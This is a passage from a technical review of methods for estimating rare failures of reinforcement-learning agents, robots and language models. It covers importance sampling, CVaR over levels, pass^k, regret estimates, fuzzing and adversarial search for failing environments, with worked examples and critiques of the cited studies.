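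In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) simulated a controller that keeps a pendulum upright while random forces push it at each of 20 steps. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but the cross-entropy method learned to sample only one side. It underestimated the failure rate by 54 percent on average. The estimates varied very little between repeated tests, so repeating the test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

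Delecki and colleagues say that earlier importance-sampling methods, including Uesato and colleagues' method, usually handle only a small number of input parameters. That may be enough to describe a level at the start of an episode, but many more are needed when new disturbances can occur at every step. For example, 200 steps with six disturbances each require 1,200 parameters.

They use a neural network to set the distribution of the next disturbance based on the current state of the system. For the pendulum, the network learned to push in whichever direction the pendulum was already leaning, which covers both kinds of fall. The weight of an episode is the product of the weights at all its steps.

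They compared the methods on four tasks, with 50,000 episodes per test and ten tests per method. The table shows the average size of the error as a percentage of the failure rate.

| Task | Failures per million episodes | Ordinary testing | Cross-entropy | State-dependent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian crossing | 59 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
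| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 22 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 66 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The smallest errors in the table are less certain than they look. Delecki and colleagues estimated the reference failure rates from 10 million ordinary episodes, which included only about 196 failures for the pendulum. This gives the pendulum's reference value a standard error of about 7 percent, larger than the 6 percent error reported for the new method. This uncertainty is too small to explain the new method's advantage over the other methods.

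More flexible sampling doesn't always help. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) extended the cross-entropy method to disturbances at every step by training one reinforcement-learning agent to test another. In Delecki and colleagues' comparison, this approach underestimated the failure rate by 91 percent on average in both aircraft tasks.

### Robots and vehicles

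*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* applies the same weights to the accident rates of self-driving cars. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) used a failure predictor both to improve and to test robots. One of their robots, a simulated four-legged Go2, failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 episodes. Failures included falls, hard collisions, getting stuck and running out of time.

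The predictor takes the robot's state and a possible bump or hollow in the ground ahead, and scores how likely the robot is to fail. It was trained on the robot's own episodes, with the last four steps before each failure as positive examples. During testing, it scores a grid of 10,000 possible bumps, and the simulator draws the risky ones more often. One percent of the sampling is uniform, so every bump has some chance of appearing.

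The original controller would have failed about 43 times in about 120,000 ordinary episodes. It failed at least 681 times in the weighted test, which gave the tester far more failures to study. After six rounds of further training and a change to when a specialised controller takes over, the estimated failure rate fell to 1.5 per 10,000.

He and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate. With only 50 trials per version, they estimated failure rates of 11.2 percent for the original controller and 3.7 percent for the final one. They also report an effective sample size, which shows how evenly the weights are spread:

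effective sample size = (sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size was only 12.44, compared with 50 if all the weights had been equal, so a few trials carried much of the total weight. The 95 percent interval for the original controller was 6.2 to 16.7 percent, about as narrow as 140 ordinary trials would give. Importance sampling can produce an interval this narrow from 50 trials, but He and colleagues calculated theirs by resampling those same trials. Resampling can't account for a heavily weighted failure that didn't occur in any of them, so the interval may be too narrow.

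The same predictor was used to choose the training scenarios, determine when the specialised controller should take over, and choose the test scenarios. If it misses some kind of failure, the training and the test will probably miss it too. He et al. acknowledge that their intervals don't include the predictor's uncertainty. A separate predictor for testing, or a larger share of ordinary episodes, would make the test more independent.

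Commercial driving software is harder to test than most research systems because it fails less often. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two learned sampling methods to a commercial self-driving truck system. The methods found rare failures where ordinary simulation had found none. The study then looked for noise patterns that the failures shared, which is more useful to an engineer than a list of crashes.

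### Safeguards for the weights

Recent work has also tried to reduce how often importance sampling fails without warning. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) points out that the variance of the estimate can be infinite even when the sampling distribution covers every failure. This can happen if the probability of some failures falls much faster under the sampling distribution than under the real one, so that their weights have no upper limit. The standard error computed from a finite test will still be finite, and may look reassuring.

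The paper's method first looks for all the regions where failures occur, then fits the sampling distribution to them, with a constraint that keeps the variance finite. It often did better than the cross-entropy method and subset simulation, especially with many variables or several separate kinds of failure.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) replaces the usual standard error with a bound that holds for a finite number of episodes. Such bounds require a limit on the size of the weights, which is another reason to include some ordinary episodes. They are also wider than standard-error intervals because they account for failures with large weights that the test may have missed.

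### Rare failures of language models

Importance sampling also works when the randomness comes from the agent instead of the level. A language model picks each word partly at random, so it may behave well a million times and then do something harmful in response to the same request. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of such events by sampling from an altered model that produces them more often. It then weights the samples to correct for the difference between the two models.

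Yang and colleagues tested this method on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and on more than 300 kinds of event, some as rare as one in a billion. In the settings that were easiest to verify, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, after accounting for compute. These models are small by current standards, and the researchers could check their results against independent estimates of the true probabilities, which someone testing a large model for an unfamiliar kind of failure usually won't have.

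*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) studies language models that answer almost every benchmark question correctly. It found that their errors cluster in particular parts of the range of possible questions. The paper uses the cross-entropy method to draw more questions from those parts, and includes some ordinary questions to limit the importance weights. Its formula for the ideal sampling distribution uses the failure probability. If a model sometimes answers the same question correctly and sometimes incorrectly, using the square root of that probability would give a more precise estimate from the same number of questions.

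## Measuring how failures are spread across levels

Agents A and B from the first section both succeed in 90 percent of episodes. A succeeds 90 percent of the time on every level, while B always succeeds on 90 percent of the levels and never on the rest. Telling them apart takes a measure that depends on how success varies from level to level. Three common ones are:

- The worst-level score is the success rate on the level where the agent does worst.
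- CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the mean success rate over the worst stated fraction of levels, here 10 percent.
- pass^k is the chance that k attempts at the same level all succeed, averaged over levels.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 0.90 | 0.90 | Neither |
| Worst level | 0.90 | 0 | A |
| CVaR at 10% | 0.90 | 0 | A |
| pass^k with k = 8 | 0.43 | 0.90 | B |

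On any level, A has a 0.9⁸ = 0.43 chance of succeeding eight times in a row. B's chance is 1 on nine tenths of the levels and 0 on the others, which averages 0.90.

Each ranking suits a different job. A is the better choice for a robot that can try again after failing. A company that can test the robot in each building first, and keep it only where it works, may prefer B, which never fails in the buildings where it passes the test.

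### Repeated success and the worst level

Let s(ℓ) be the agent's success probability on level ℓ, which is 1 minus its failure probability. Then:

pass^k = average over levels of s(ℓ)ᵏ

As k grows, pass^k approaches the share of levels that the agent always solves. For a given mean success rate, pass^k is lowest when the agent succeeds equally often on every level, and rises as its failures become concentrated on a few levels.

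Pass^k is easily confused with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With k = 8, pass@k is almost exactly 1 for A and 0.90 for B, so it ranks A above B, the reverse of their order under pass^k.

A developer maximising pass^k has little reason to work on the levels where the agent does worst. Raising the success rate on a level from 0 to 0.5 adds only 0.004 to that level's pass^8, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.57.

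The obvious way to estimate pass^k is to raise each level's observed success rate to the power k, but the result is too high on average. If the true success rate is 0.5, the true pass^8 is 0.004, but ten episodes per level would give an average estimate of 0.024. For a level with c successes in n episodes, an unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of k episodes that contain only successes:

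C(c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k episodes from n. With k = 8 and ten episodes, the estimate is 1 for ten successes, 9/45 = 0.20 for nine, 1/45 = 0.02 for eight, and 0 for fewer. The estimate is very coarse for a single level, but its average over many levels is useful.

The worst-level score, which is the lowest success rate observed on any level, can underestimate an agent's true success rate. If an agent has a true success rate of 90 percent on every level and plays ten episodes on each of 1,000 levels, its worst-level score will most likely be 50 percent. The score also tends to fall as the tester adds levels, so it isn't comparable between test sets of different sizes.

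### CVaR over levels

CVaR uses more of the data than a single worst level. The tester sorts the n levels by success rate, from the worst, s₁, to the best, sₙ. If the chosen fraction is α (alpha), the tail contains m = α × n levels, and:

CVaR at α = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_m)/m

With α = 100 percent, this is the mean success rate. With a small enough α, it is the worst-level score.

Chan and colleagues calculated CVaR over one agent's episodes rather than over levels, and it can also be calculated over attackers. When each episode can only succeed or fail, CVaR over episodes doesn't distinguish A from B. Both fail in a tenth of their episodes, so the worst tenth contains only failures and CVaR at 10 percent is 0 for both. A report should always state what the worst 10 percent is taken from, such as levels, episodes or attackers.

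Rutherford and colleagues, who proposed CVaR over levels, consider hand-designed test mazes arbitrary. They also argue that such mazes don't test the main claim for many training methods, that the agents can cope with the worst levels as long as these are solvable. Their procedure is:

1. Draw 10,000 random levels and make sure that the goal is reachable on each.
2. Run the agent for ten episodes on every level.
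3. Find the α percent of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Run the agent again on those levels and report the average success rate from the new episodes only.
5. Repeat this for every training run, and report the mean and standard error over runs.

In JaxNav, one of their environments, a simulated robot uses distance sensors to cross a walled area of 11 by 11 metres. They trained ten agents with each method. The methods included training on random levels, replaying levels with high estimated regret (PLR and ACCEL), and their own method, SFL, which picks levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always.

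All the methods had similar success rates over the full set of levels. On the worst levels, SFL did better than the other practical methods for a wide range of α. In Minigrid, a simpler set of mazes, most methods also did about equally well on the hand-designed levels, but SFL was significantly better on the worst random ones. A tester who used only the overall average or the hand-designed mazes would have missed most of the difference.

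The size of the difference depended on the level distribution. When Rutherford and colleagues halved the maximum amount of wall, SFL kept its lead in JaxNav, but the methods performed very similarly in Minigrid. "Solvable" can also mean different things. In tests with four robots, the researchers checked that each robot had a path to its goal, which doesn't guarantee that the robots can get past one another in a narrow corridor.

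### Why the worst levels need fresh episodes

The rerun in step 4 corrects a selection bias. Some levels look bad only because the agent was unlucky there, and choosing the worst-looking levels favors these.

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on each of 2,000 levels. No level is worse than any other, so the true CVaR is 0.5 for every α. The tester runs four episodes per level and, on average, sees this:

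| Successes in four episodes | Number of levels | Of these, in the worst 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 125 |
| 1 | 500 | 375 |
| 2 | 750 | 0 |
| 3 | 500 | 0 |
| 4 | 125 | 0 |

The worst quarter contains 500 levels. If the tester scores them on the same four episodes, the result is:

(125 × 0 + 375 × 0.25)/500 = 0.1875

This matches the 0.19 that Gilewicz and colleagues found in a simulation of this example. A reader would conclude that the agent has serious trouble on a quarter of the levels, when it does equally well on all of them.

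Running more episodes reduces the bias only slowly. The same calculation gives 0.30 with ten episodes per level and 0.44 with 100. The bias is larger for a smaller tail. With ten episodes per level, the worst 1 percent would appear to have a success rate of 0.09. The bias disappears only if every repeat of a level gives the same result.

Rerunning the worst levels adds few episodes when the tail is small. The first pass in Rutherford and colleagues' procedure takes 100,000 episodes, and running the worst 1 percent of levels for another ten episodes each adds 1,000.

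In October 2026, Gilewicz and colleagues used an alternative called cross-fitting, which doesn't require the tester to wait for the first results before planning the second run. They ran every level in two passes of four episodes. They chose the worst quarter of levels from the first pass and scored those levels on the second. They swapped the roles of the two passes and averaged the two results. In their simulation, this gave an estimate of 0.49, and the true value was 0.5.

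Neither correction finds the true worst levels with certainty. Suppose the agent's success rate is 0.4 on half of the levels and 0.6 on the other half, so the true CVaR at 25 percent is 0.40:

| Method | CVaR at 25%, on average |
|---|---|
| True value | 0.40 |
| Rank and score on the same four episodes | 0.17 |
| Rank on four episodes, score on fresh ones | 0.45 |
| Rank on ten episodes, score on fresh ones | 0.43 |

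Fresh episodes give an unbiased score for the chosen levels, but about a quarter of the levels chosen after four episodes belong to the better half, so the corrected figure is slightly too high. This error is much smaller than the original bias and shrinks as the tester uses more episodes to rank the levels.

### How concentrated are the failures?

The mean and CVaR together show what share of all failures happened on the worst levels:

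share of failures in the worst α = α × (1 − CVaR at α)/(1 − mean success)

For agent A, the worst 10 percent of levels contain 10 percent of the failures. For agent B, they contain all of them.

In the quadruped results, W01-TEK robots trained with ordinary domain randomisation had a mean success rate of 84.5 percent on the easier random terrain and a cross-fitted CVaR of 84.6 percent over the worst quarter of levels. The levels that looked worst in one pass were no worse than average in the other, so the formula places only a quarter of the failures in the worst quarter. Barkour robots trained with the easy version had a mean of 59.5 percent and a CVaR of 48.4 percent, which places about 32 percent of the failures there.

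One explanation for W01-TEK is that the details of the terrain didn't matter much at this difficulty. Another is that four episodes are too few to find the bad levels when the robot usually succeeds. A level's description also covers only the terrain, but the robots receive random speed and turning commands too. If a robot falls whenever it is told to turn sharply, those falls will look like bad luck spread over all levels. Adding the command to the level's description would show that they are concentrated in sharp turns.

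### Comparing two agents level by level

CVaR averages performance over each agent's own worst levels, so two agents can have the same CVaR and fail on completely different levels. This difference matters to someone who could use one agent on some routes and the other on the rest.

To look for such differences, Rutherford and colleagues drew a domination heatmap. It places each level according to two methods' success rates on it, averaged over training runs, with one method on each axis. Brighter cells contain more levels. In the JaxNav comparisons, the top right corner was bright because both methods solved many of the same levels. More of the remaining levels lay on the side of the diagonal where SFL had the higher success rate, so SFL was better overall, but the other method did better on some levels.

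Averaging over training runs hides differences between agents. A level that half of the agents always solve and the other half never solve appears at 50 percent, the same as a level that every agent solves half the time. Someone choosing a single agent to deploy should draw the heatmap for individual agents.

Chance alone also scatters points on both sides of the diagonal. If two identical agents each play 40 episodes per level and succeed half the time, each will be ahead on about 46 percent of levels, and their success rates on a level will differ by 9 percentage points on average. With 10 episodes per level, the average difference will be 18 points.

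Gilewicz and colleagues therefore added a noise reference. For each level, they average the two methods' success rates and calculate how much the observed success rates of two sets of episodes would typically differ if both had that average as their true rate. They then average this expected difference over the levels and compare it with the average difference they observed. If the two are about equal, they have found no difference between the methods beyond chance. They also report the share of levels on which each method is ahead, the share of ties, and the mean difference with a bootstrap interval.

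### Regret

CVaR over success rates works only if the tester can remove unsolvable levels. Otherwise they fill the tail and every agent scores 0. Regret avoids this problem by comparing the agent with the best that anyone could do on the same level:

regret on a level = best possible return − the agent's return

In a larger maze with walls, with the same rewards as the five-by-five one and a discount factor of 0.99, regret works out like this:

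| Level and behaviour | Best return | Agent's return | Failure rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off, agent times out | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Goal walled off, agent steps straight into lava | 0 | −1 | 100% | 1 |
| Goal 6 steps away, agent takes 30 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0% | 0.20 |
| Goal 30 steps away, agent times out | 0.75 | 0 | 100% | 0.75 |

An agent incurs no regret for failing to reach an unreachable goal, but it does for dying on the way when it could have stayed put. The third row shows that regret also counts slow successes, so it differs from the failure rate on solvable levels.

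Many training methods try to keep the largest regret on any level as small as possible, a goal called minimax regret. In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, a teacher looks for levels with high regret while the agent learns to solve them. The agent's minimax-regret guarantee holds only if the two reach an equilibrium, where neither can improve by changing only its own strategy.

Some regret can't be removed. Suppose a reward of 1 is behind the left door in one level and the right door in another, and the agent can open only one door and can't see where the reward is. The best possible return on each level is 1, because some policy always opens the correct door. But any single agent gets an average return of 0.5 over the two levels, so its average regret can't fall below 0.5. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*,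 point out that regret in such cases doesn't show how much more the agent could learn. A tester shouldn't interpret it as a fault in the agent either.

### Estimating regret

Outside small mazes, the best possible return is usually unknown, so the training methods estimate regret from the agent's value function, V, which predicts the return the agent will get from its current position.

Positive value loss (PVL) measures by how much, on average, things go better than the agent predicted. At each step, the prediction error is:

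δ_t = reward + γ × V(next observation) − V(current observation)

The method adds up the errors from step t onwards, giving less weight to later ones, and replaces negative totals with 0. It then averages over the T steps of the episode:

PVL = (1/T) × Σ_t max(Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k, 0)

λ (lambda), a setting between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights shrink. The idea is that an agent that keeps doing better than its own predictions probably hasn't finished learning the level.

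Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) uses the highest return that the agent has ever achieved on the level, R_max, in place of the best possible return:

MaxMC = (1/T) × Σ_t (R_max − V(o_t))

where o_t is the observation at step t.

Both formulas divide by the length of the episode, but true regret is a property of the whole episode. In MaxMC, the division turns a sum of gaps into an average gap. In PVL, it makes the same surprise count for less in a longer episode. Suppose an agent expects to get nothing on two levels, then reaches each goal by the shortest route and earns 1, so its true regret is 0 on both. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the values that Rutherford and colleagues used in JaxNav, PVL is 0.77 if the episode lasts 10 steps and 0.17 if it lasts 100.

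MaxMC can underrate the hardest levels. If the agent has never reached a level's goal, its highest return there is 0, and the level's score is also 0 if the agent correctly predicts that it will fail. A solvable level that the agent always fails therefore gets the same score as an impossible one, although its true regret may be the largest of any level.

### Do the estimates track regret?

Rutherford and colleagues checked both regret estimates, MaxMC and PVL, on 2,500 JaxNav levels, chosen so that the agent's success rates (s) were spread evenly between 0 and 1. True regret on levels like these is close to 1 − s if they are solvable, so a good estimate should fall as the success rate rises. MaxMC instead rose slightly, and it did not correlate with learnability, s(1 − s), which is highest on levels the agent solves half the time. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores varied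 so much that some levels the agent had already mastered ranked alongside the ones it was still learning.

Rutherford and colleagues conclude from this that the estimates track success rate rather than regret. However, the correlations are weak, and the analysis compares the estimates with success rate and learnability, not with regret. Their data on which levels the methods kept for further training are more persuasive. Averaged over training, agents already solved the levels kept by PLR about 85 percent of the time and those kept by ACCEL 94 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the levels chosen by SFL. The high rates for PLR and ACCEL may be partly because most random levels were easy, but a method that was good at finding high regret should have avoided easy levels.

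The researchers suspect the value function is the problem, because a robot that sees only part of its surroundings can't predict its return accurately. To test whether regret itself was the problem, they trained agents on solvable levels chosen by 1 minus the success rate, which is close to true regret. These agents matched SFL in single-robot JaxNav, on both the worst levels and the hand-designed ones. When the researchers also allowed unsolvable levels, the same score did badly because it kept selecting them.

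Monette and colleagues followed this up in Minigrid, where they could calculate regret exactly. Their method, NCC, keeps a set of levels and learns how often to train on each, with a term that stops it from concentrating on a single level. On Rutherford and colleagues' CVaR test, agents trained with NCC and exact regret did much better on the worst levels than agents trained with any other method in the comparison.

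This supports the view that regret is a good target when it is calculated correctly, but two results complicate it. Monette and colleagues mention in a footnote that giving PLR the exact regret didn't improve on MaxMC, so a better score was not enough without a different way of using it. In XLand-Minigrid, a harder set of tasks where exact regret wasn't available, NCC beat earlier methods only when it used learnability. The CVaR results there and in a third environment roughly matched the ordinary averages, so measuring the tail doesn't always change the ranking.

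PVL and MaxMC both depend on the agent's own predictions, so a poor value function can raise or lower the score regardless of how well the agent acts. They are tools for choosing training levels, and a test report shouldn't present them as measurements of regret. If the best return is unknown, the tester can report failure rates on levels that at least one agent has solved.

### Tails over repeated runs

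Tests of language-model agents have begun to include similar measures. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the agent downloads trade records from a simulated service, deals with errors and duplicates, and submits a clean set. Each run gets an F₁ score from 0 to 1, which combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of correct records that were submitted.

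Under the benchmark's original software, which retried failed requests and removed duplicates automatically, seven models submitted identical data on the duplicates task. No measure of spread could have separated them. The researchers therefore left these jobs to the models, ran eight models on five tasks with ten random seeds each, and reported:

- the worst score in the 50 runs;
- CVaR at 20 percent, which is the mean of the ten worst runs;
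- Reliability@τ (tau), the share of runs that score at least τ, with τ = 0.9 by default.

| Model | Mean | Worst run | CVaR at 20% | Reliability@0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.720 | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 60% |

The means are almost equal, but Haiku's worst runs scored higher than GPT-5's, and GPT-5 more often got a nearly perfect score. Which model looks more reliable depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75 instead of 0.9, Haiku's reliability would be 100 percent, since even its worst run scored 0.787.

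The difference in CVaR comes almost entirely from one run in 50. Only 14 of GPT-5's runs scored below 0.9, and the ten worst averaged 0.72, so just one of them can have scored 0. The other nine must have averaged 0.80, about the same as Haiku's ten worst. The run that scored 0 might reflect a real weakness, but the tester would need more runs to find out how often such a failure happens.

Zhang and colleagues did this for another model, GPT-4o, which sometimes scored 1 and sometimes 0 on the duplicates task, seemingly by chance. In 30 further runs, it succeeded 14 times and failed 16 times. The model began every run by asking for page 0, which didn't exist. The successful runs were the ones in which it then tried a different page number. This explanation is more useful to a developer than a summary of the tail.

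They describe Reliability@τ as similar in spirit to pass^k, which they credit to τ-bench, an earlier test of language-model agents. Unlike pass^k, Reliability@τ counts each run separately. It is the share of runs that score at least τ, so it would be 90 percent for both A and B.

A tester can distinguish those two agents by reporting the share of levels on which the success rate is at least the threshold τ. With τ = 0.9, this is 100 percent for A and 90 percent for B. With τ = 0.95, it is 0 percent for A and still 90 percent for B. Estimates are unreliable for levels where the success rate is close to τ. With ten episodes per level and τ = 0.9, A would score about 74 percent instead of 100, because by chance it would succeed fewer than nine times on the remaining levels.

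### What each measure hides

Very different agents can get the same score on each of these measures. The examples assume 1,000 solvable levels:

| Measure | One agent | Another agent with the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Worst level | Never solves one level, always solves the rest | Never solves any level |
| CVaR at 10% | Never solves 100 levels, always solves the rest | Never solves 900 levels, always solves the rest |
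| pass^8 | Always solves 900 levels, never the rest | Solves every level 98.7% of the time |
| Share of levels solved at least 90% of the time | Always solves 900 levels, solves the rest 89% of the time | Always solves 900 levels, never solves the rest |
| Mean regret, with the goal 6 steps away | Always takes 30 steps | Takes 6 steps, but times out in about 21% of episodes |

Reporting the mean success rate alongside the measure would show the difference in every row. Measures based on success rates don't distinguish a timeout from a catastrophe. The levels where the agent dies most often may not be the ones where it gets stuck most often, so if some failures are catastrophes, the tester should also rank the levels by catastrophe rate. The tester should then report the average catastrophe rate on the worst levels, again measured on fresh episodes.

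### Choosing the tail fraction

The right fraction depends on whether the same people always face the bad levels. If each customer uses the robot in one building, and the company would accept poor service for one customer in 100 but not for one in 20, CVaR at 5 percent is more relevant than CVaR at 25 percent. If the same robot visits a different building every day, nobody faces a bad level permanently, so the mean matters more.

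The tail also has to contain enough levels. The standard error of CVaR is at least the standard deviation of the success rates in the tail divided by the square root of the number of levels there. If that standard deviation is 0.3, the standard error is at least 0.03 with 100 levels and 0.09 with ten. To have 100 levels in the tail, a tester needs 400 levels in total if the tail is the worst 25 percent, but 10,000 if it is the worst 1 percent.

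A fraction that is too small may also make every agent look equally bad. If no agent can solve the hardest 5 percent of levels, CVaR at 1 percent will be 0 for all of them. A pilot test can reveal this, and the tester should then choose the main fraction before the real test.

Rutherford and colleagues plotted CVaR for a range of fractions, which lets readers choose their own. Readers can also calculate the success rate between two points on such a curve. If CVaR is 0.20 at 1 percent and 0.65 at 10 percent, the average success rate on the levels between those points is:

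(0.10 × 0.65 − 0.01 × 0.20)/(0.10 − 0.01) = 0.70

Readers need both figures to see that this agent has serious trouble on about one level in 100 and moderate trouble on another nine in every 100.

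## Testing on adversarially chosen environments

Random test levels may never include an arrangement that defeats the agent. An attacker searches for one by running the agent on a level and using the result to choose the next, until it finds a failure or uses up its budget. This gives the tester more failures to study, but the tester can't estimate the failure rate from their number because the attacker doesn't draw from the level distribution. Importance sampling can correct for this only if the tester knows how likely the attacker was to choose each level, which is unknown for most attackers.

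### What a search can prove

Suppose an attacker finds a five-by-five maze on which the agent always walks into lava. If all 13,800 mazes are equally likely, the agent's failure rate is at least 1/13,800, or about 0.007 percent, but it could also be 50 percent. If levels differ in a continuous quantity such as friction, a single level has probability zero, so finding one failure puts no lower limit above zero on the rate.

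The lowest return found is also a one-sided result:

true minimum return ≤ lowest return found

Both quantities compared here are expected returns on a level. A better attacker might find a lower expected return, so an unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues warn in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (2019) that many models looked robust against weak attacks but had essentially zero accuracy against stronger ones. Most of that evidence came from image classifiers.

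The inequality can fail if the tester uses the result of a single unlucky episode, so the worst levels need fresh episodes, as they do for CVaR.

### The numbers an attack produces

| Number | What it measures | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attacks that make the agent fail | What counts as one attack |
| Lowest return | Mean return on the worst level, or against the strongest attacker, found so far | How many attackers the tester tried, and how well tuned they were |
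| Failures per budget | Failures found in a fixed number of episodes or hours | Speed of the simulator and of the search |
| Diversity of failures | Number of distinct groups of failures, or the average distance between failures | The features used to compare them |
| Opponent win rate | Share of games that a trained opponent wins against the frozen agent | How long the opponent trained |

The attack success rate is the easiest measure to misread. Suppose an attacker starts from 100 mazes and tries 20 changes to each. The agent fails in 150 of the 2,000 episodes, and these failures come from 60 of the starting mazes. The attack success rate is then 7.5 percent if counted per episode, or 60 percent if counted per starting maze. Trying 200 changes to each maze would probably raise the per-maze rate even though the agent is the same.

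Some attackers also produce scores that can be mistaken for failure probabilities. In *RoboFail*, Sagar and Senanayake (2024) trained an attacker to choose among 20 changes to a robot's surroundings, such as a red cube or a green table. They interpret its probability of choosing each change as the robot's probability of failing under that change. But the attacker's probabilities add up to 1, so a robot that always fails under all 20 changes could get a score of 5 percent for each, while a robot that fails half the time with a red cube, and never otherwise, could get nearly 100 percent for the red cube. Sagar and Senanayake warn that a low score doesn't necessarily mean a low probability of failure. The scores can rank the changes for one robot, but with only 20 changes, it would be simpler to run 100 episodes of each and count the failures.

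### Simple mazes that defeat strong agents

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues tested agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view. Such agents had recently matched human performance, on average, on randomly generated mazes. The researchers searched for maze structures on which the agents did badly.

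Kohli and colleagues, who describe the same work, used derivative-free optimisation. This method uses only the agent's score on each maze and requires no access to the agent's network. A basic search changes a few walls, runs the agent several times, keeps the change if the score falls, and repeats. DeepMind also developed a search that uses a learned failure predictor.

The search found mazes, some of them surprisingly simple, on which the agents completely failed to reach the goal. Random sampling almost never produced a maze with a high failure probability, so an ordinary test would have missed these failures. The failure probability stayed high even after the researchers removed many of the walls, so the agents were not simply getting lost in complicated mazes.

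The failures also occurred in other agents, including some with significantly different architectures. This suggests that the agents shared the cause, perhaps a bias in their training mazes. A collection of failing levels is therefore worth keeping as a quick first test for the next agent. Passing that test would show only that the new agent avoids the old failures, since a new search might find others.

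### What the search budget buys

Programmers have long tested software by fuzzing, or feeding a program many generated inputs to see which make it crash. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared five fuzzers with plain random testing. They tested agents in MountainCar, in BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, and in CARLA, a driving simulator. They gave each method 12 hours per environment and ran every test five times.

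The definition of a crash differed between tasks. In BipedalWalker, a crash meant that the robot fell within 300 steps. In CARLA, it meant either a collision or a failure to arrive within 200 steps, so the CARLA count mixes collisions with timeouts.

The BipedalWalker results were:

| Method | Tests run | Unique crashes | Crashes per 100 tests | Groups of inputs | Groups of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
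| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 15.8 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 16.4 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.3 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

All six rows describe the same agent, so the fourth column can't be its failure rate. In a separate test on 1,000 random configurations, the agent failed 1.6 percent of the time.

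Which fuzzer looks best depends on whether the budget is measured in tests or hours. QDFuzz, which searches for crashes that differ in behaviour, found the most crashes per test. MDPFuzz found the most per hour because it ran nearly three times as many tests. Random testing found more crashes than four of the five fuzzers because it spends no time deciding what to try next. Kang and colleagues point out that earlier studies often left random testing out of their comparisons.

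Speed matters less when the simulator itself is slow. In CARLA, every method ran only about 1,900 to 2,400 tests. MDPFuzz found 291 crashes on average, QDFuzz 195 and random testing 157. But for both fuzzers, the standard deviation between runs was more than half the average. With only five runs, QDFuzz's lead over random testing could easily have arisen by chance.

Two crashes count as unique if either the starting point or the robot's path differs, so thousands of nearly identical falls can all be unique. This is why the researchers also grouped the crashes, once by the inputs that caused them and once by how the robot moved. On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz, which stops a test early if it resembles previous ones, found crashes from the widest range of inputs, but they fell into only two groups of behaviour. (The paper's text once calls its score of 8.0 output diversity, but the results table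 lists it under inputs.) Researchers who report a diversity score therefore need to specify whether it measures inputs or behaviour.

Different fuzzers rarely found crashes from the same starting points, so relying on any one of them misses many crashes. Kang and colleagues also retrained the walking robot on the crashes that each fuzzer had found. After the robot was retrained on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 41.5 percent fewer crashes, but MDPFuzz found 30.7 percent more and random testing found 15.1 percent more. A developer who had rerun only QDFuzz would have reported a large improvement in robustness. On the 1,000 random configurations, the failure rate rose from 1.6 to 1.9 percent, but that is only three more failures and could be chance.

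### Keeping the attacker away from impossible levels

An attacker rewarded whenever the agent fails can wall off the goal, making the level impossible. Searching instead for levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's return, would avoid this, but the tester would need to know the best possible return on each level.

Kang and colleagues count a crash only if a second, independently trained agent succeeds on the same level. Their second agents rarely failed under random testing (0, 0 and 2.5 percent of the time in the three environments). But a level that the second agent fails may still be solvable, and the check discards every failure the two agents share. The maze experiments suggest that shared failures can be among the most interesting.

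In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the tested policy as the check. They study three models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. These models learned from demonstrations, not reinforcement learning, but an attacker can test any frozen policy in the same way.

The attacker Q-DEG changes 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera and the light, as well as some colours. If a change contradicts the robot's instruction, the software repairs it. For example, if the robot has to pick up the bowl next to the plate, the bowl must stay near the plate.

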